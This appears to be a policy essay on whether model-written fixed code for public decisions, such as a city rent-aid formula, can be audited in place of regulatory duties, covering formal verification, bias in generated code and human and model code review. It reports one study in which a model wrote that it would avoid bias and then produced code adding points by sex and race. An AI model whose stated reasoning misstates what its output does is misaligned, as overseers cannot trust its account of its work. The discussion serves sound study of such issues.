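Siboni and colleagues tried to prove properties of all 174 of their steel-mill programs. Their audit has five layers and takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

| Layer | What it does | Result for the 174 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Code structure | Looks for forbidden operations, missing outputs and similar faults | Warnings but no errors; 45% contain a division with no guard against zero |
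| Interval analysis | Works out the range of possible outputs | Could not confirm that the requested cut stays in range for 55% |
| Specifications | Lists 11 requirements for the other layers to check | No requirement that a program make progress |
| Automated proof | Tries to prove requirements for all valid inputs | Proved the three safety rules for every program |
| Testing | Runs each program on 207 inputs | 92 programs never adjusted rolling speed to force or temperature |

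The proofs are an advantage of code, because they do not apply to neural controllers. But when Siboni and colleagues ran the audit tool on the full set, they found five defects in the tool. Two caused false alarms about 22 programs, and two others made parts of the tool crash.

The fifth defect produced false proofs. One requirement is that a thicker slab should get a larger cut. When the tool could not translate a line into logic, it sometimes kept an old value and continued. It therefore "proved" the requirement for 63 programs by analyzing a cut that never changed. One of them was the best performer, which breaks the requirement by requesting a 2.0 mm cut for a slab 7.00 mm thick and only 0.7 mm for one 7.05 mm thick. A separate mistake made the tool compare a formula with itself, so it "proved" another requirement for all 174 programs, while the corrected version proves it for 98.

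After the repair, the tool no longer reports any program as proven to meet the thickness requirement and relies on tests instead. The tests find 13 programs that violate the requirement but miss the best-performing program, which also violates it. An auditor who trusted either the original proof or the later tests would have approved a program that breaks the requirement.

The valid safety proofs also cover only the cuts a program requests, not the forces those cuts produce. Over 81 simulated jobs, the best-performing program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for a simple hand-written controller. The proofs also hold only for a stated range of inputs. Programs crashed in five simulations with a mill setting of 60 mm, above the 50 mm maximum assumed in the audit.

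### Where inspection stops

Size is the most obvious obstacle to inspection. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has argued that even a transparent kind of system can be too large for a reader to understand. Rudin accepts a version of this point, noting that people can handle only about seven items at once and that some algorithms produce 200 conditions where five would do. Model-written code can make the problem worse. Trooskens and colleagues measured complexity by counting the independent paths through a program, and found an average of 23.8 paths in their generated code, compared with 8 in human code.

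Readable code can also be secret. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Courts cannot see how it works because the formula is a trade secret. An exemption based on auditability can hardly apply to code that no independent person may see.

Published code may not be the code that made a decision. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a system to account. An outsider also needs the inputs and the full operating environment, because other software can alter what a program does. The city could publish a cut-off of 35 while an old server still used 40, and reading the published code would not reveal the difference.

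This gap is fairly easy to close for fixed code if the city prepares for it. Desai, in *Algorithms and the Law*, suggests asking for a commitment, which others can later verify, about how software was built. The city could publish a digital fingerprint of its program, a short string of characters that changes whenever the file changes. An auditor could then confirm that the file is the promised one, rerun a sample of real applications and compare the results with the letters that tenants received. But this works only if the city has kept the applications and the results, so inspection depends on record-keeping, one of the duties that an exemption would remove.

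The meaning of the data can also change. If the city's database began to record arrears in weeks, an applicant four weeks behind would get the points meant for someone four months behind, even though the code and the proof about arrears had not changed. Pawlak and colleagues describe this risk for stored programs in general. Their system stops if a column disappears, but if a column of costs switches from dollars to thousands of dollars, the program keeps running and gives plausible but wrong answers. They suggest comparing the ranges of values in each new file with the old ones, but they have not yet evaluated this check, and it would not catch every change. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) makes a related objection to Kroll and colleagues, that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes outside the code.

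Inspection also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print "refused". If one could, it could also determine, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever. We would hide the program's output and add a last line that prints "refused", so the new program would print the word only if the original finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. One practical consequence, according to Desai, is that no tool can detect every possible crash in every program.

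Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so it is a weaker objection to the exemption than it may appear. People can still settle questions about a particular program, as in the proof about arrears. A tool that never gives a wrong answer will sometimes have to return "unknown", as the repaired steel-mill audit does.

### Small programs in restricted languages

Supporters of an exemption can reply that programs for administrative decisions rarely need the full power of a programming language. The rent-aid program has no loops, so it always finishes, and a tester can answer any question about its outputs by trying all 550 possible inputs. A language that allowed only arithmetic, comparisons and lookups in fixed tables would ensure that every program finished. It would also help proof tools by excluding operations that they cannot translate. Siboni and colleagues'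 tool could not prove the thickness requirement for any program because all 174 use a list operation of this kind.

Pawlak and colleagues have built a more restrictive system for the dashboards of several European cities. When an official asks for a chart, the model fills in a short specification instead of writing a program. The specification names a chart type and an indicator, such as the share of waste that is not recycled. The platform checks that both are on its approved lists, and a built-in component draws the chart, so no model-written code runs. Pawlak and colleagues consider this less flexible than a program but much safer.

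The reply works well for the rent-aid program and for many forms, fees and eligibility tests, but less well where the rules themselves are complicated. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating legal provisions into formal rules still often introduces inconsistencies and logical mistakes, and that most formal notations struggle with exceptions and references between provisions, both of which are common in benefits law. A restricted language makes it easier to establish what a program does, but someone must still check whether the program matches the law. An exemption for all fixed code would also cover larger programs and programs written in unrestricted languages.

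### Which duties inspection can replace

Inspection helps most with duties about how a program reaches its result, and least with duties about its effects on people or what happens after launch. The table shows how much it helps with the European duties and with the American duties to explain decisions and allow appeals, assuming that the code is short, an independent person is allowed to read it, and the city can show which version it ran.

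| Duty | Effect of inspection | For the rent-aid program |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | Replaces most of the work | The formula and the applicant's three facts give the whole calculation, but the city must still send it |
| Documentation | Replaces part | The code describes the rule exactly but gives no reasons for the weights or the cut-off |
| Logging | Makes it cheaper | The city can store the application, the version and the result, and recalculate the rest |
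| Robustness and security | Makes it cheaper | Testers can try all 550 combinations, but must also try blank and false entries |
| Risk management | Makes it cheaper | The tests show which households the formula refuses, but not how much a refusal harms them |
| Information for users | Makes it cheaper | Caseworkers can see which facts the score leaves out, but not how often it is wrong |
| Accuracy | Leaves it untouched | Someone must compare the results with households' actual need |
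| Data governance | Leaves it untouched | Someone must collect realistic applications for testing |
| Human oversight and appeals | Leaves them untouched | A caseworker needs the time and authority to overturn a refusal |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Leaves them untouched | Someone must notice if the arrears field changes from months to weeks |

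## How a model's judgments enter the code it writes

A reader of the rent-aid program's code can see that it deducts eight points for an employment gap, but not why it deducts eight or whether anyone at the city wanted a deduction at all. The city had asked only for a program that ranks applicants for emergency rent aid. Thousands of different programs would satisfy that request, and the model had to produce one of them.

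### What a request leaves open

A computer cannot run an instruction as vague as "put the neediest first". It needs exact inputs, numbers and conditions, and the model supplies any that the request leaves out. Training makes some continuations more likely than others, so the model tends to fill these gaps with whatever is common in similar code.

| Choice left open | In the rent-aid program | A different choice and its effect |
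|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Arrears, dependants, employment gap | Adding a pending eviction would favour tenants who are about to lose their homes |
| Weights | One month of arrears counts as much as two dependants | At 10 points per dependant, a household with two months of arrears and two dependants would get aid |
| Threshold | 35 points | At 30, a single person three months behind would get aid |
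| Definitions | Any employment gap over six months | The program could ignore time spent on childcare, study or illness |
| Missing data | No rule, so a blank work history counts however the database happens to store it | Treating every blank as a long gap would cost those applicants eight points |
| Exceptions | None | A caseworker could waive the cut-off for a tenant fleeing violence |
| Order of rules | Irrelevant, because the program only adds and subtracts | If one rule refused anyone a year behind and another helped anyone facing eviction, a tenant in both groups would get the result of whichever rule came first |

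Two applicants might each have three months of arrears and one dependant, but one has worked without a break while the other took eight months off for childcare.

```
no gap:           10 × 3 + 5 × 1      =  35   aid
childcare break:  10 × 3 + 5 × 1 − 8  =  27   refusal
```

The applicant who took the break owes the same number of months' rent and supports the same number of people. The penalty would make some sense in a credit check, where a lender wants to know who will repay. But a rent-aid fund wants to know who needs help, and a long gap could just as well add points. The model may have carried the penalty over from lending or hiring code, but nothing in the formula can confirm this. A comment in the code such as "steady work suggests the tenancy will last" would not settle it either, because the model would have written the comment too.

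### Rules written from general knowledge

Some researchers have had models write rules this way on purpose. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a dataset's column names and the outcome to predict, but none of the data. The prompt included one example, a finished decision tree about iris flowers. Each model picked the columns it rated most important, set the cut-offs and wrote a tree with at most two levels of questions. In response to a further prompt, it turned the tree into a Python function. Much like the rent-aid formula, the result is fixed code in which every number comes from the model's general knowledge.

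Knauer and colleagues tested these rules against the true outcomes in 15 small datasets. On average, the models' trees did significantly worse than trees that an algorithm had learned from the data, although they did better on 27% of the datasets. On one credit-scoring dataset, the data-trained tree scored 1.00 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the four models' trees scored between 0.45 and 0.73. The models did comparatively well on two private medical datasets about recovery from injury, where there were few past cases to learn from. The results on the public datasets may overstate the models' ability, because at least one model had partly memorised more than half of the public datasets the researchers checked.

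*Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) stays closer to the standard way of growing a decision tree. An ordinary algorithm counts how often each answer goes with each outcome in past cases, then picks the question that best separates the outcomes. In this method, a language model estimates those frequencies instead. The paper reports that the resulting trees can compete with trees trained on data.

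So a model's general knowledge can produce useful rules, and the trees are easy to read. But a reader cannot tell from a tree's text how accurate it is. Both groups could tell good trees from bad ones only because someone had recorded the outcome of each case, and the city has no such records for rent aid.

### A formal test for bias in code

Most research on the judgments in generated code concerns protected attributes such as sex and race. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, define bias by comparing two people who differ in only one such attribute. If *f* is the program, *x* stands for all the other facts about a person, and *a* and *b* are two values of the protected attribute, the program is biased when, for some person,

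```
f(x, a) ≠ f(x, b)
```

In one example, a model asked to write a function that picks people suited to journalism wrote a condition that excludes anyone transgender. The test that follows from the definition runs the function on several copies of one person that differ only in gender. If the results differ, the function counts as biased.

The rent-aid program passes this test for sex because sex is not an input, so swapping it can never change a score. The employment gap may still act as a proxy for sex, because in many places women are more likely than men to stop work to care for children. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, all with three months of arrears and one dependant, and 30 of the women but only 10 of the men have a long gap. The program gives aid to the other 70 women and 90 men, so the women's success rate is 78% of the men's. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated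 by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) describes a rule of thumb from American employment regulators that treats anything below 80% as a sign of possible indirect discrimination. The rule concerns hiring rather than rent aid, but it suggests a difference of this size deserves attention.

The formal test misses the gap because a proxy does harm through differences in *x* between groups, and the test holds *x* fixed. It compares a woman and a man who each took eight months off, and the program treats those two alike.

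The verdict also depends on which attributes count as protected. Rabbi and colleagues use seven: age, sex, race, religion, education, marital status and employment status. If the city added employment history to its own list, the rent-aid program would fail, because it gives one applicant 35 points and the other 27. People have to draw up that list, and they cannot derive it from the code.

### How often generated code is biased

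Five studies cover most of the evidence. In *FairCoder* (2025), Du, Huang and colleagues show a model a finished function that starts at zero and adds or subtracts points for harmless attributes, then ask for a similar function that scores candidates for one of 540 occupations or 320 college majors, or patients for one of 95 medical treatments. The list of attributes now includes sensitive ones, such as race or family income, and an automated checker extracts the points that each group receives. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues reuse these tasks to test whether a model's code is less biased when the model writes out its reasoning first.

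The other three studies vary the request. Rabbi and colleagues wrote 343 tasks with neutral descriptions, 51 of them about social benefits. Chen and colleagues had models write rules that predict credit risk, income and reoffending, then ran 100 functions per setting on records from public datasets. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) told models they could use any of the listed attributes and counted which ones affected the result.

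| Study | Models | What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 11, including GPT-4o and several small open models | A combined score for leaving the attribute out or treating groups evenly, where 1 is best | 0.63 to 0.93; 0.86 for GPT-4o |
| Rabbi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, CodeLlama 70B and Google's codechat-bison | Programs whose output changes with any of the seven attributes | 28% (CodeLlama) to 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
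| Sun and colleagues | Nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters | Programs that give groups different points | 64% without written reasoning, 40% with it |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini | Functions where changing the attribute alters the result for a tenth of people, a threshold the researchers chose | For sex, 21% and 32% in credit code, 78% and 84% in income code |
| Bui and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5 Mini | Programs that use a given sensitive attribute | About 59% of programs built from if-statements |

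A high FairCoder score does not mean that biased code is rare. The score equals *R* + *E* − *R* × *E*, where *R* is the share of functions that leave the attribute out and *E* measures how evenly the rest spread their points. A model that used the attribute in 40% of its functions, with an evenness of 0.65, would score 0.86, the same as GPT-4o.

Bui and colleagues also asked the same models to write programs that train a machine-learning model, and sensitive attributes appeared about 88% of the time. Those programs would not count as fixed code, so the lower figure is the relevant one. They do show that models choose their inputs selectively, since Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive attributes in them but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as a person's favourite colour.

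In *FairCoder*, models tended to avoid the best-known stereotypes about sex and race but showed more bias on age and class. All 11 models gave extra points to college applicants whose parents had advanced degrees. Most favoured applicants from high-income families, although GPT-4o was more balanced, and most preferred younger job candidates. Some of the biases favoured groups that have often faced discrimination. Most models preferred Hispanic college applicants, and the GPT models stated that raising women's scores in male-dominated jobs promotes diversity. No one had asked the models to adopt that policy, which some readers will welcome and others will oppose.

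The direction of the bias also varies with the model. When race affected the outcome in Rabbi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favour Black people, codechat-bison white people and CodeLlama Asian people. Lowering the randomness setting from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the share of biased programs from 28% to 65% for CodeLlama but cut it from 40% to 19% for codechat-bison. A city that changed its supplier, or lowered the randomness to get more consistent drafts, could end up with a different policy without knowing it.

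### How far the test prompts resemble real requests

All five studies offer the model protected attributes as possible inputs, and FairCoder's sample function encourages it to give points for everything on the list. This matters because the wording of a request has a large effect. Chen and colleagues tried four versions of the request for credit code with GPT-4o:

| What the request tells the model | Functions biased by sex |
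|---|---|
| Use every listed attribute | 62% |
| Choose the attributes you consider essential | 21% |
| First say which facts a credit check needs, then look at the list | 1% |
| Sex is a protected attribute; now choose | 0% |

The third version did not reliably reduce bias. When it was used for code that predicts reoffending, the share of functions biased by race rose from 7% to 80%. Naming the protected attribute reduced the share of biased functions to zero in every case tested.

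The number of harmless attributes a model can choose from also affects how often it uses sensitive ones. Bui and colleagues asked for if-statements that predict crime rates in American communities. Llama 3.3 70B used the sensitive attributes 90% of the time when it was offered five harmless attributes, but 20% of the time when it was offered 90 harmless attributes.

The percentages therefore describe what models do when given sex or race as an option, and they are poor estimates of how often programs in actual use discriminate. If the city's form does not ask for race, a program that runs on the form cannot use race directly. Real prompts could still include such attributes, however. An official might paste in every column name from a benefits database, and Bui and colleagues point out that such data increasingly include sensitive attributes, partly because laws such as the AI Act encourage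 organisations to collect them for bias audits. Current models may also behave differently from those tested, since GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, is among the newest in any of the studies.

None of the studies measures bias through proxies, which is a more serious limitation for the rent-aid case. Bui and colleagues, Rabbi and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all acknowledge this. A program that penalises time off for childcare but never mentions sex would count as unbiased by sex in every study. The figures could thus overstate explicit bias in practice while leaving out the proxy bias that the rent-aid program may have.

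### What reduces it

Telling a model to be fair does not work reliably. When Rabbi and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step and consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness", the share of biased programs rose from 61% to 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 40% to 56% for codechat-bison, and fell only slightly for CodeLlama. They suggest that reasoning about a stereotype can bring it into the code. Bui and colleagues also found general instructions to avoid bias ineffective.

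Sun and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not mention fairness. It cut the average across their nine models from 64% to 40%. Qwen3-32B fell from 56% to 7%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 60% to 64%. Average code quality dropped from 0.72 to 0.59, as rated by a tool that looks for errors and poor style. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it is unclear which difference explains their conflicting results.

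Deciding on the inputs before any code is written has worked better. Chen and colleagues' most effective prompt does this for a single attribute. Rabbi and colleagues found something similar when they divided the work among several copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When one copy set out the requirements, another produced the design, and others wrote and tested the code, 24% of programs were biased, compared with 36% when a single copy did everything. Telling every copy to consider fairness raised the figure to 31%.

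The researchers then built a separate fairness checker. It sorts the inputs into those the task needs and those the code must not use, reviews the code against that list, and rewrites the code up to three times. The share of biased programs fell from 48.4% to 16.9%, and the code also became better at using the inputs the task needs. Bias by race fell from 2.9% to 0.3%, and bias by sex from 4.1% to 0.6%. Bias by employment status fell proportionally less, from 22.2% to 16.6%, and accounted for nearly all the remaining bias.

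Rabbi and colleagues' explanation applies to the rent-aid program. Employment and income are correlated, so a condition about employment looks reasonable in code about money. The association that leads one model to write the condition also leads the reviewing model to approve it. A city that had a second model check the eight-point penalty could easily find that the penalty passed. The experiment used one older model and ran each task once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the explanation does not depend on them.

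Repairs may also fail to carry over to new kinds of decision. Sun and colleagues trained a detector for biased reasoning and had another model rewrite the passages it flagged. On the hiring, college and medical tasks, this cut the average share of biased programs from 56% to 9%. On 32 tasks outside that set, which included public benefits and housing, the share fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%.

Their work also gives reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning explains why its code is the way it is. In one case, a model asked to score candidates for a teacher-training course wrote that it should be cautious about bias and avoid disadvantaging certain groups, then produced code that adds a point if the applicant is male or belongs to a racial minority. The city could save the model's reasoning alongside the rent-aid formula, but the reasoning might not match the formula.

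### When the rule already exists

A model can also get a rule wrong when the request leaves little open to interpretation. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) gave GPT-4 four short legal statements in English and asked it to translate each into a formal logic that a computer can run. Wiles ran the results, asked for corrections where they looked wrong, and accepted all four. Three of them turned out to express a different rule from the original statement, even though the code ran and looked plausible.

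One statement required anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie to leave the room. GPT-4's check returned "true" for everybody, including Alice, who should have stayed because she was wearing a tie and was not blond. Three of the four tests the model had written were supposed to return "true", so the code appeared to work.

Under another statement, if a manager has a duty to do something, the manager's secretary must write it down. The code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had written beside one test that there should be no obligation, "as Dave is not a manager", but the code still imposed one.

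The last faulty translation concerned a satellite that had to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as zero kilometres away.

Wiles missed all three errors until preparing the paper. The study covered four statements in a single session, with a model from January 2024 and the author as the only judge, so it cannot establish how often such errors occur. Wiles expects newer models to translate better. Still, the study shows how readable code can mislead a motivated reader who already believes that it matches the law.

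Wiles could compare the code with an English sentence in each of these cases, and a single well-chosen test exposed each error. The eight-point penalty has no such sentence to compare it with.

### Whether a visible weight is easier to remove

Supporters of an exemption can use much of this evidence for their own case. The biased lines in these studies were all in plain text, where researchers could find them with automated tools, and deleting a line is far easier than removing a bias from a neural network's parameters. The strength of this argument depends on whether the problem is an explicit attribute, a proxy or something the program leaves out.

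For explicit attributes, the reply is largely right. Du and colleagues' checker agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. Bui and colleagues used a language model to list the inputs that affect each program's result, and it was correct for 98% of a hand-checked sample. Anyone can find the inputs in a program as short as the rent-aid formula, and static analysis can find them in longer programs. If sex is among them, the city can delete the term and run the program again. The swap test also works on an opaque model, since it needs only the outputs, but a failed test does not show what to repair. Leaving sex off the form may not help if the model also reads a letter from which it can infer the applicant's sex. Fixed code therefore has an advantage for explicit attributes, provided that someone checks it before the city uses it.

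Proxies are harder to find because the evidence lies outside the program. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose system learns that people from a certain postcode often default. The postcode looks neutral but may also indicate skin colour. It quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who call this a "redundant encoding", meaning that other data already contain the protected attribute. A reader of the rent-aid program can see that it uses employment gaps, but needs data on applicants to learn whether women have more of them. With that data, an auditor could compare success rates for women and men just as well under an opaque model. Readability adds a short list of possible proxies, three in this case, and a way to test the effect of removing each one.

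Removing a proxy can also be the wrong decision. Barocas and Selbst observe that withholding such variables often removes information that matters to the choice. The employment penalty is an easy case because nobody can say what it is for, but the points for dependants are harder. Where most single parents are women, these points probably help women more than men, but household size plainly affects how much help a household needs. Readers can see the points in the code and easily change them once someone has questioned them, but whether they should depends on what the fund is for.

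The reply is weakest when the code omits a consideration, because there is no line to find or delete. A tenant who is two months behind, has no dependants and faces an eviction hearing next week scores 20 and gets nothing, as would the same tenant without a hearing. A reader who asks whether the program considers evictions can get a definite answer, because it has no such input. An opaque model that reads whole applications might consider the hearing, but nobody could be sure that it did. However, the reader of the program has to think to ask about evictions. Rabbi and colleagues could measure how often generated code ignored a fact it needed only because they had listed the relevant facts for each task in advance, and nobody at the city has written such a list for rent aid.

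## Whether reviewers can keep up with generated code

Someone who reads the rent-aid program closely may wonder why it ignores eviction hearings. Someone faced with 500,000 lines may never reach the line that matters. The time a review takes depends on three numbers:

```
hours of review = lines of code ÷ lines read per hour × number of reviewers
```

### How fast people can read code

The reading rate in this formula comes from research that is mostly 15 to 35 years old. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a project at the networking company Cisco that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product. They found far fewer faults per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at once. The article recommends reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for an hour at most. Smart Bear, which made the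 reviewing software, analysed the data.

Other work suggests that even 400 lines an hour is too fast. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied 617 programs and found that developers who read at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of code defects. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 experiment in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, but in 0.8% at 750. At one organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), reviewers who read colleagues' code at just over 200 lines an hour found 68% of defects, while developers who read their own code at over 700 found 14%. Speed probably explains only part of that difference, because people may also overlook their own mistakes.

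### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had the AI model Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the old version had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days.

| What one person reads once | Lines | At 400 lines an hour | At 200 lines an hour |
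|---|---|---|---|
| The rent-aid program | 4 | 36 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Bun's old Zig code | 535,496 | 1,339 hours | 2,677 hours |
| Bun's Rust code in July | about 780,000 | 1,950 hours | 3,900 hours |
| Every line the translation added | 1,009,272 | 2,523 hours | 5,046 hours |

Even at the lowest figure, about 1,340 hours, reviewing Bun would take 15 people working eight hours a day for all 11 days. Checking a translation properly means reading both versions, which would take about 3,300 hours, or twice that with a second reviewer. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, as much as 195 people could read in the same time.

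A full review would still have been possible. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun by hand, whereas reading the Rust code once would take one engineer about 1,950 hours. But reading code can easily cost more than having a model write it. Claude's work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, while one reading would cost $195,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. An organisation that pays for a full review gives up much of the saving that made model-written code attractive.

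Sumner read a lot of the code himself, next to the original, but relied mainly on other checks. At least two separate copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. The finished program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. By July the team knew of 19 things the translation had broken and had fixed them all.

A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have missed one of these faults, because the two lines involved look almost identical. Both languages have a command that checks a condition and stops the program if it is false. Bun's developers had put a necessary step, adding a file to a list, inside such a condition. Zig always carries out the step, but the matching Rust command works only in the version that developers use for testing, so the step was missing from the version that users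 receive.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to the reliance on tests. According to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese news report, he asked why tests that supposedly validated a million unreviewed lines of Rust had not caught the bugs in the Zig version. "Unreviewed" is too strong, given how much Sumner read, but the point about the tests is fair. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, and the tests had not kept those bugs out.

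Unlike the rent-aid program, Bun makes no decisions about people, and its old version and tests showed what the new version should do. A person can read the rent-aid formula in under a minute and try all 550 inputs soon after. But the city could still take weeks to decide whether to deduct eight points for an employment gap, and the formula for review hours doesn't include that time.

### How people review generated code

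People might make up for the volume by reading model-written code more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 software practitioners. Each reviewed four files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eyes. In two of the files, labels attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool and quoted the prompt, though people had written all the code. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others without it, so the researchers could isolate the label's effect.

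Participants looked longer at labelled passages, by up to 15 seconds or 60% for a 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped the same distance across the text, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading, though many participants believed they had been more thorough. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find faults.

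Seven participants treated the quoted prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it. That check would not help much with the rent-aid program, because the city's request neither asked for an employment penalty nor ruled one out.

Reviewers also have to decide where to look when a change covers many files. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with the software company JetBrains and 17 practitioners, who listed 64 difficulties with model-written changes. The practitioners then voted on which groups of difficulties were dangerous, and trust received 12 of the 17 votes. One complaint was that models present risky and harmless passages with the same confidence.

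Together they designed a tool that marks the risk of each file and line. Of 43 practitioners who saw a demonstration, 63% expected it to reduce their effort, but the study did not measure whether it helps people find defects. The researchers discarded another 54 survey replies because language models appeared to have written them. The tool's usefulness would depend largely on what it counts as risky. The eight-point penalty is a simple subtraction that cannot crash, so a tool that looks for coding faults would probably mark it as safe.

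Records from software projects show that people often approve code without visible review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in the average project, 34.5% of changes written by AI agents and 30.5% of those written by people went into the shared code with no human review, so the practice is not new. But reviews of agent-written changes were less independent, because the reviewer was more often the person who had run the agent.

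The speed of approval is harder to interpret. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined one set of agent-written changes in which 57.7% of the accepted changes were merged within six minutes of their creation. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour could read 40 lines in that time. Some of these changes may have been that short, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' changes contain fewer lines on average than people's. It also suggests that developers give agents tasks that suit them, which would make quick approval more reasonable.

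The total volume of code has still grown. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted an AI coding agent. The number of lines added rose by 281% in the first month, although the gain faded after two months. The paper also cites data on more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. These figures describe software teams, and a benefits office with no programmers may find it harder to keep up.

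### Models as reviewers

Supporters of an exemption can reply that models have the capacity to read code that people don't have time to review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection, partly because human reviewers were never very good at finding faults. It cites research that found more comments about style, small improvements and the author's intent than reports of defects, and a study at Microsoft that concluded reviews there rarely found deep logic errors. A model could therefore miss some faults and still review code as well as people do.

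Shen and colleagues tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 proposed repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. AI agents had written the repairs, and all of them passed a standard set of tests. Using stricter tests and a recheck of every verdict, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every repair at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table shows six of the nine combinations of model and effort setting.

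| Model and effort | Wrong repairs accepted | Correct repairs rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Suppose a team receives 1,000 such repairs and 167 are wrong, about the share that the stricter tests reject. Opus at high effort would accept 76 of the wrong repairs and reject 48 good ones, for about $120 in total. This would raise the share of correct repairs among those accepted from 83% to 91%. The model is therefore a cheap and useful filter, but it would still miss nearly half of the wrong repairs.

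These results may be too harsh on the models. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checked. Where the request clearly did require it, Opus at high effort accepted only one of six wrong repairs. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong repair, the model described the fault in its comments but treated it as unimportant. Because the requests were vague, it is unclear whether this was a mistake. The city would have the same trouble judging a model that approved the eight-point penalty. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses models as reviewers.

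A reviewing model can also break code that works. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another produce the final version of each, without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Repaired | Broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.19, then $0.44 |
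| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.19, then $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.23, then $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.23, then $0.38 |

Review by a second model improved the weaker model's code but either did not improve the stronger model's code or made it worse. An organisation that already writes its code with the best available model may therefore gain little from having a second model review it. The experiment's design probably exaggerates the harm, because the reviewer had to submit a program every time, which may have led it to rewrite code that already worked. A reviewer that could run tests might do better.

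Models can also help human reviewers instead of replacing them, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers received model-written reviews. The reviews helped them find additional minor problems but not additional serious ones, and didn't save them time.

### Whether an opaque reviewer brings the opacity back

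Suppose the city buys a 20,000-line benefits program and launches it because the code passed a model's review. Although people could read the program, nobody has. The city is then relying on a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect, which is the problem fixed code was supposed to solve.

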